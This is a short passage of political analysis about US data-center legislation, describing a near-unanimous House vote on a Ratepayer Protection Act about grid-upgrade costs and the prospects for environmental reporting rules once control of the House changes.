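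Legislation on domestic data centers can attract Republican votes when it concerns household electricity costs. In September, the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have state regulators consider making data centers above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats later blocked it. The bill does not require compute reports, but nearly every hawk in the House must have voted for it, and it treats large data centers as a matter of public interest. Once Democrats take over the House in January, Barragán's committee can take up the environmental reports without first winning support through a security argument.
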